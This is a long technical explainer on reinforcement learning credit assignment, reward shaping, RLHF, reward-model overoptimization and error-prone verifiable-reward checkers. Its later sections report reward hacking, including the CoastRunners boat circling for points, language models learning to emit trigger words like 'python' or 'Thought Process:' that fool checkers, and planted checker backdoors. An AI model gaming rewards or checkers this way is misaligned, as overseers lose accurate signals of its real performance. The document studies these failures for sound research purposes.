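When several agents share one reward, each agent's credit also depends on what the others did. A common solution is the **difference reward**, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. This is counterfactual credit applied to agents. If one agent fetches the key and another opens the door for a team reward of 1, each gets a credit of 1, because the team would have earned nothing without it. The credits add up to 2, but this doesn't matter for training. The subtracted reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

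Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, identified two practical problems with difference rewards. They usually require a separate simulation for each agent, and designers have to choose a default action, which is often difficult. Their method, COMA, replaces the simulations with a critic that sees the whole game during training. It replaces the default with the average over the agent's own policy:

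credit for agent a = Q(what everyone did) − average of Q over a's possible actions, with the other agents' actions fixed

The critic computes Q for all of one agent's actions in a single pass. Otherwise, it would need an output for every combination of the agents' actions, which would be 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each.

The team tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit and saw only its immediate surroundings. These are the average percentages of battles won in 35 training runs:

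| Units on each side | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The shared critic accounts for most of the improvement, and the counterfactual baseline adds another 4 to 10 points. In the mixed battle, COMA did worse than a simple rule that makes the units advance and attack one enemy at a time. Foerster and colleagues expected larger teams to be harder because the critic is more difficult to train and the agents have to coordinate their exploration.

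Similar methods now train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits a "thinker" with the difference between the result it and a "solver" get together and the result the solver gets alone.

### Why these methods have not replaced advantage

Four of these methods give the same credits for a successful key-and-door run, but they disagree if the agent takes the key, turns left and leaves the door closed:

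| Method | Successful run | Failed run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage | 1/4, 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 0, −1/2 |
| RUDDER | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, −1/2 |
| COMA (a separate agent for each choice) | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, −1/2 |
| Hindsight credit, based on the return | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value (defaults: skip, leave closed) | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the failed run, where the door stayed closed, RUDDER still rewards taking the key because it made success more likely at the time. COMA gives taking the key no credit because the key made no difference with the door closed. The Shapley value assigns no penalty even to leaving the door closed, since that is already the default.

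Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a measure of credit guides learning and how easily an agent can learn it. Causal measures are more reliable when conditions change, but they are hard to learn from experience. Ordinary action values are easier to learn and contain just enough information to choose good actions. Each alternative needs something extra, such as a simulator, a default action or another network whose errors affect the credit. Pignatelli and colleagues also note that methods like RUDDER have no formal guarantee of improving on TD learning, although they have consistently done so in experiments. A designer who already has a working critic and no long delays in reward has little reason to switch to an alternative.

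### When credit can be measured at all

The most reliable way to measure an action's effect is to return to the same state and try a different action. According to Zhang, the program must restore exactly the same state before each action, then continue with the same policy, scoring and kinds of chance events. The difference between the two actions' average results is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of taking one instead of the other. In the key-and-door task, over many restarts, taking the key gives an average result of 1/2 and skipping it gives 0, so taking the key is worth 1/2 more than skipping it and 1/4 more than choosing by coin flip. Using the same random numbers for both actions can reduce the noise, but it doesn't change the average.

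It is often impossible to restore the exact state in which an action was taken. Foerster and colleagues built COMA around a learned critic partly because they couldn't rewind StarCraft to an arbitrary moment. Feeding a language model the same text again doesn't necessarily recreate its exact internal state, and it doesn't restore a website or file that the model has changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much their results differ.

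Learning credit from old recordings is riskier. Zhang proves that if the recordings leave out part of the state, they may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an operator can press button A or button B, and a warning light is on half the time. The operator presses A when the light is on and B when it is off, and always succeeds. The recordings include the button and the result but not the light. Two different worlds fit them equally well (1 means success):

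| | Light on, press A | Light on, press B | Light off, press A | Light off, press B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The operator produces only the results in the first and last columns, which are the same in both worlds. In world 1, A always works and B works half the time, so choosing A over B has an average effect of +1/2. In world 2, B always works and A works half the time, so the average effect is −1/2. Neither more recordings of the same kind nor a better algorithm can show which world is real.

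Recording the light wouldn't be enough either, because the operator never presses B when it is on or A when it is off. Zhang's conditions for learning from recordings are that the recorded state accounts for everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and that both actions have some chance of occurring in that state. An agent that chooses at random, with probabilities based only on what it has recorded, meets both conditions as long as it keeps trying each action. If the operator had flipped a coin to choose the button, A would have succeeded every time in world 1 and only half the time in world 2.

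## Writing a reward function by hand

These methods for assigning credit assume a reward that somebody has to define. For many narrow systems, an engineer writes a short program that scores each step based on the situation, the action and what happened next. Training maximizes the sum of these scores, so the program has to rank whole courses of behavior correctly. The engineer can check this by adding up the rewards over complete episodes.

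### Which changes to a reward matter

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task can also wait in front of the door, or walk away on its first step, which ends the episode. With no discounting, five reward functions give these totals:

| Reward function | Succeed in 3 steps | Wait 10 steps, then succeed | Walk away at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for success | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, doubled | 2 | 2 | 0 |
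| 1 for success, +1 per step | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 for success, −1 per step | −2 | −12 | −1 |
| 1 for success, −0.1 per step | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank, so the best policy stays the same. REINFORCE would make updates twice as large, but halving the step size cancels that. Adding 1 per step teaches the agent to prolong the episode. Subtracting 1 per step teaches it to finish sooner, but the quickest way to do that here is to walk away. With a penalty of only 0.1 per step, a quick success still earns the highest total. If every episode lasted exactly three steps, none of these per-step constants would affect which policy is best, because each would shift every total by the same amount.

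### The reward hypothesis

Sutton, who developed TD learning, also proposed the **reward hypothesis**: we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. The preferences have to meet five conditions:

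- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
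- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard conditions for rational choice in economics, and they guarantee that we can give every history a number. However, the reward for a step might then depend on everything that happened before it. The fifth condition removes this dependence, so that

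value of a history = reward for its first step + γ × value of the rest

Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward function of this kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. The reward is then unique except for its scale, because the theorem compares histories of every length, including unfinished ones. If only complete episodes matter, some changes other than rescaling are also harmless.

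Some sensible goals break the conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the average risk of an accident at or below 1%. A cautious route earns $10 with no risk, and a fast one earns $30 with a 2% risk, so the company must choose the cautious route. But if a coin flip decides whether the taxi goes out, the fast route has an average risk of 1% and earns $15 on average, against $5 for the cautious one. The company now prefers the fast route, which violates independence, so no single reward function can produce both choices.

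Goals that penalize variation can break the fifth condition. Suppose an agent gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. It can't do this without a record of the first number. Adding that number to the description of the situation fixes this.

Completeness also excludes goals that involve values nobody can compare, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up these goals. The hypothesis is therefore true of goals that meet the five conditions, but designers can't assume that every goal meets them.

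### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that can't be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the history. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

A smaller case shows why this fails. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and has to turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Call the rewards for turning left and right L₁ and R₁ in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ in the second:

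- Acceptable totals: L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂
- Unacceptable totals: L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable totals therefore can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The designer can remove this obstacle by including the robot's first turn in the description of the second room, then giving a reward of 1 for a turn in the other direction. Bowling and colleagues classify tasks like this as violations of their fifth condition. They reject another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the task specifies what the agent should do in a situation it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that situation produce the same events, so in their view neither should count as better under any goal. Rejecting that example seems right for most engineering purposes,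 but designers can easily run into the two-room problem by leaving something out of what the agent observes.

Abel and colleagues also provided an algorithm that takes a full description of a small environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random lists in environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward, and such lists became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

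Another option is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proved that this can express any set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies don't involve chance. But most training methods need one number to maximize, so somebody still has to combine the rewards.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A **sparse reward** depends only on the result, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is easy to specify correctly, and sometimes it is enough. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle using only a penalty for falling over. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

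This worked because a beginner falls almost immediately. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 meters, so each penalty came soon after the mistakes that caused it. Reaching a distant goal is much harder to learn from a sparse reward, because a beginner almost never gets there.

Designers therefore often use a **dense reward**, which gives feedback at most steps. Adding hints to a reward to speed up learning is called **reward shaping**. Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles for reward, defining the task and providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Shaping causes problems when the agent can collect the rewards for these hints without doing the task.

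### Hints that cannot change the best policy

In the key-and-door task, a natural hint is a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key. But if the agent can drop the key, it can pick it up again and collect another 0.5. Two pickups earn as much as opening the door, and the agent can repeat this until the episode ends.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for how promising it is. The hint for moving from s to the next situation, s′, is the change in potential:

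F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, we can add up the hints over an episode of T steps, discounting each one like any other reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, which it can't influence. The hints therefore shift the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any hint that depends on the step but doesn't have this form, there are tasks in which it changes the best policy.

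For the key-and-door task, we can set the potential to 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. If the agent takes the key, drops it, takes it again and then succeeds, its rewards are:

| Step | Plain bonus | Change in potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the key | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop the key | 0 | −0.5 |
| Take the key again | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turn left | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
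| Total | 2 | 1 |

With the potential, dropping the key subtracts exactly the reward that picking it up added, so the loop yields no net reward. The reward on the last step is also reduced by 0.5, because the potential has to be 0 at the end. Otherwise an agent could gain reward just by ending an episode in a promising situation.

The formula also needs the factor γ. If γ = 0.9 and the designer leaves the factor out, the agent receives 0.5 for the pickup and loses 0.5 one step later, when discounting reduces the loss to 0.45. Each loop then gives the agent a net reward of 0.05. With the factor included, the agent receives 0.45 for the pickup, which the discounted loss cancels.

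A shaped reward, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the TD error with the designer's guess, Φ, in place of the learned value. In the key-and-door task, if the designer guessed the agent's values perfectly, the shaped rewards would equal the advantages. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several learning methods, an agent trained on shaped rewards makes the same updates as one trained on the original rewards with Φ added to its initial value estimates.

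A good potential is therefore a good guess at the value of each situation. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way 80% of the time. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A bad guess can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

### The bicycle and the boat race

The second task in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) was to ride to a goal while staying upright. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point, gaining reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and losing none on the way back.

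Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a simple numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives a total of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If the bonus is replaced with a potential that rises by 3 at each position toward the goal, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. Going forward and back now loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

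A better-known case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Most of those players were presumably trying to win the race, so the 20% difference is evidence that the score measured racing poorly, not that the agent drove better.

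DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behavior to shaping that wasn't potential-based. This is partly right, since the targets acted as hints about the route, and a potential based on the boat's position would give no net reward for a full circle. However, the theorem only guarantees that shaping won't change which policies are optimal under the original reward. OpenAI's reward included nothing for finishing, so the developers would also have had to add a reward for that.

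Credit assignment worked in both cases, because the agents learned what earned the most reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also happens in coding agents.

### How experts write rewards in practice

Mistakes like these are common in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. At least 13 used hints about how to drive, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers reviewed in detail, eight used hints, but none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

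Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten papers included enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those, the trip that crashed had the higher return.

They tested all nine by asking how much risk each reward function would accept. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a trip that crashes halfway totals −30, and staying parked earns 0. Driving is worthwhile if the probability of success, p, satisfies

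100p − 30(1 − p) > 0

This is true whenever p is above 23%, so the best policy would drive even if it crashed on three trips out of four. To accept no more than one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

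A designer might reply that a huge penalty would teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true level as the driving improves. This makes the leniency a temporary training aid instead of part of the task.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

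They also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, spend an hour writing a reward function. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

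The available algorithms could learn from the obvious sparse reward, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97% of the participants added hints, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

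The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 at every step, while one that leaves to find food risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting −1. Most participants (83%) similarly rated how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that the rewards would add up over time.

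Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one algorithm and not others. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on the same task with Q-learning and ranked them by how long the agent went without hunger. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. With one reward function, the agent went without hunger for about 13,000 of 400,000 steps at 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. In another test, of 107 reward functions with deep networks, the sparse reward performed best for both PPO and A2C.

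These results come from a single toy task. Engineers on real projects have more than an hour, but their tasks are also much more complicated than choosing four numbers. Together with the driving papers, the results suggest that designers should write down the true reward separately, check it on whole episodes, and add hints only if the agent can't learn without them.

### Rewards written by language models

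Language models can now do much of this trial and error. The best-known system is *Eureka* (2023), which works in a loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes a batch of reward programs.
2. The system trains an agent with each program and scores the results with a separate fitness function, such as the success rate.
3. The model gets the best program and a summary of how training went, and writes a new batch.

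The loop is necessary because a first draft may not run or may train a poor policy. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of the tasks its developers tried, but that a person still has to define good performance by supplying the fitness function.

A crude fitness function limits the results. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained with methods like Eureka reach the final goal but often don't follow the instructions for how to do the task, which a success rate doesn't measure. Their system breaks the task into parts and uses a model that can process images to review what the agent did, summarize what went wrong and revise the reward code.

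The language model faces its own credit assignment problem. If a reward program has five terms and the agent fails, the model has to work out which term was responsible. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that earlier systems left the model to infer this from training results. Its method for teams of agents instead gives the model direct measurements of which actions the rewards favor and how they divide credit among the agents.

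Other recent work tries to search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes the candidate programs into a tree and explores the promising branches. *EvoNav* (2026) creates rewards for robot navigation by altering and combining earlier ones. *R^2E* (2026) divides the search among three roles, shifts gradually from trying new ideas to refining good ones, and keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards. Training an agent to test each candidate still takes the most computation, and *RF-Agent* acknowledges that its tree search doesn't remove this burden.

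Sometimes what the agent observes limits it more than the reward does. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that searches over both. The reward was often the limiting factor in robot control, but in grid puzzles that required several steps of reasoning, the main limit was what the agent could observe, as with the robot that needed to remember its first turn. Improving only the reward or only the observations failed badly in at least one of the two areas.

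Automatic search has made it easier to find a dense reward that trains an agent well in simulation. But it may have the weakness that Booth and colleagues found, because a reward chosen for its results with one learning algorithm may not suit another. It also needs a fitness function that a computer can calculate. For goals that people can recognize but can't write as a formula, such as a helpful answer, developers usually train a reward model on human judgments instead.

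## Learning the reward from people or computing it with a checker

People can tell a good summary from a bad one, or see whether a simulated robot landed its backflip, but nobody can write a short program that scores either. A program that counted words or looked for certain phrases would miss most of what makes a summary good, and an agent would learn to hit the word count or include the phrases. People's scores are also unreliable, because one person may give a 7 to a summary that another gives a 5. They usually find it easier to say which of two attempts is better. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), developers collect such comparisons, train a network called a **reward model** to predict them, and use its output as the reward.

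### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the method as a loop:

1. The agent, which acts randomly at first, records clips of its behavior.
2. A person or a program compares pairs of clips.
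3. The training program fits the reward model to the comparisons.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and the loop starts again.

The reward model scores every step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. Since the person only picks a clip, training the reward model involves its own credit assignment problem of determining which steps made that clip better. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), people had to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. The program saved effort by showing people the clips on which several reward models disagreed most.

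To turn scores into predicted choices, developers use the **Bradley-Terry formula**, which dates from 1952. If r is the reward model's score, then:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 and the other 2. This gives the person's choice a probability of 27%, so training pushes the first score up and the second down, each with a gradient of size 0.73. If the scores had been reversed, the size would have been only 0.27.

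The reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged 0.

The formula also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For chat, a single scale seems to be a fair approximation. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight language model, people rated answers on nine attributes. The ratings showed one dominant quality factor, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. However, raters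 cared most about coverage when the model was weak and more about focus once training had improved it, so a reward model fit only once can go out of date.

### The penalty for drifting

OpenAI's 2022 system first learned from example answers. It then wrote an answer to a prompt, received one score from the reward model, and ended the episode. PPO used that score as the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

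reward = r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has 100 tokens and training has made each one 3% more likely, the whole answer is about 19 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the trained model's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has drifted from the starting model.

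Without the penalty, the model may exploit flaws in the reward model and produce nonsense, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers also use the penalty to keep the starting model's style.

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model gives 90% probability to an answer that scores 0 and 10% to one that scores 1. The best policy raises the probability of the better answer to only 23% with β = 1, but to 86% with β = 0.25.

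**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) solves this formula for the reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the result is β × log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy's probabilities can replace the scores. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, then with β = 0.5 the reward gap is 0.69 and the predicted preference for A is 67%. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, as if it were a classifier, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that this worked as well as or better than existing RLHF methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning.

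### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want. Training that pushes its score high enough leads to **over-optimization**, in which true quality peaks and then falls while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization without paying for human labels. Instead of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

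The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000.

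Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The KL penalty stopped the drift from the starting model sooner, much like ending training early, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise followed bell curves with the same variance, quality would keep rising at half the rate of the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must be involved. One possibility is an error that the policy can increase, such as extra score for long answers.

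DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. A parabola in d fit about equally well, so the exact shape isn't settled.

### How much data buys how much drift

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

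√min(log M, K)

One analysis treats training against a reward model as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The expected best of m draws grows only as √(2 log m), and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. Once the drift K exceeds about log M, further drift brings no real improvement and risks over-optimization.

They tested this with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root. If we ignore the formula's constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%.

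These experiments all used models as the standard of quality. Reflection AI's training run used human judgments, with five annotators per comparison and new labels every two weeks. Its reward came from a language model that compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. In the first version, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second, quality leveled off early. The developers switched to stronger judges and reference answers and added penalties for the exploits they found, such as unnecessary follow-up questions. Quality then rose throughout training. Their automated comparison predicted a 56.5% win rate for the finished model against a rival, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time.

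### Rewards computed by a checker

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so developers don't need human judgment. The program might compare a final number with an answer key, run unit tests on code, or check a formal proof. Developers call a reward based on such a check a **verifiable reward**. These checks are inexpensive, and many developers assumed that models couldn't easily exploit them.

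However, even a small error rate matters when a system rarely succeeds. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts:

| Share of attempts that are right | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |

Training can still work in the first row if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain why. A right answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

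J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Here J is 0.98, so right answers still have a large average advantage. But the reward is noisier, so the system needs roughly three times as many attempts to average out the noise. At J = 0 the system learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers.

The same 2% can be much more harmful if the errors aren't random. Suppose the wrong answers that pass all contain a phrase that causes the checker to accept them. Writing that phrase then earns the same reward as solving the task, and the system already writes it about twice as often as it solves the task. The average change in an action's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so training will tend to widen this gap.

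### How often checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several kinds of checker. The first two rows below come from the same set of mathematics problems, MATH-500, and the third from a different test. The values of J follow from the error rates:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program with fixed rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
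| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Checkers that use fixed rules make most of their errors because of how an answer is formatted. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

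Unit tests tend to have the opposite problem, because they can't cover every way that code might fail. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a program that searched for weaknesses found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Even a formal proof checker only guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement is a wrong translation of the original problem, a valid proof can earn a reward for solving the wrong problem.

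Language models that act as checkers can be easy to fool. Some approve an answer that consists only of a colon. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted wrong answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

A checker's error rates can also change as the system it checks improves. One checker that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens during training.

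### What checker errors do to training

Random errors often do little damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B learned from rewards that were reversed on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, which J alone doesn't predict.

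Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker passed wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. When it worked 50% of the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally, presumably because correct answers earned more reward.

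This also happens with flaws that nobody planted. In one run with a language model as the checker, 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the checker further on the tricks found so far prevented these collapses, but a new search still found other tricks that worked.

Rejecting right answers is usually less harmful, because it removes useful credit without rewarding anything wrong. In one comparison, repairing these errors raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. (Models also learned to work around them. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model began answering in Chinese.)

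The general pattern seems sound, but 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

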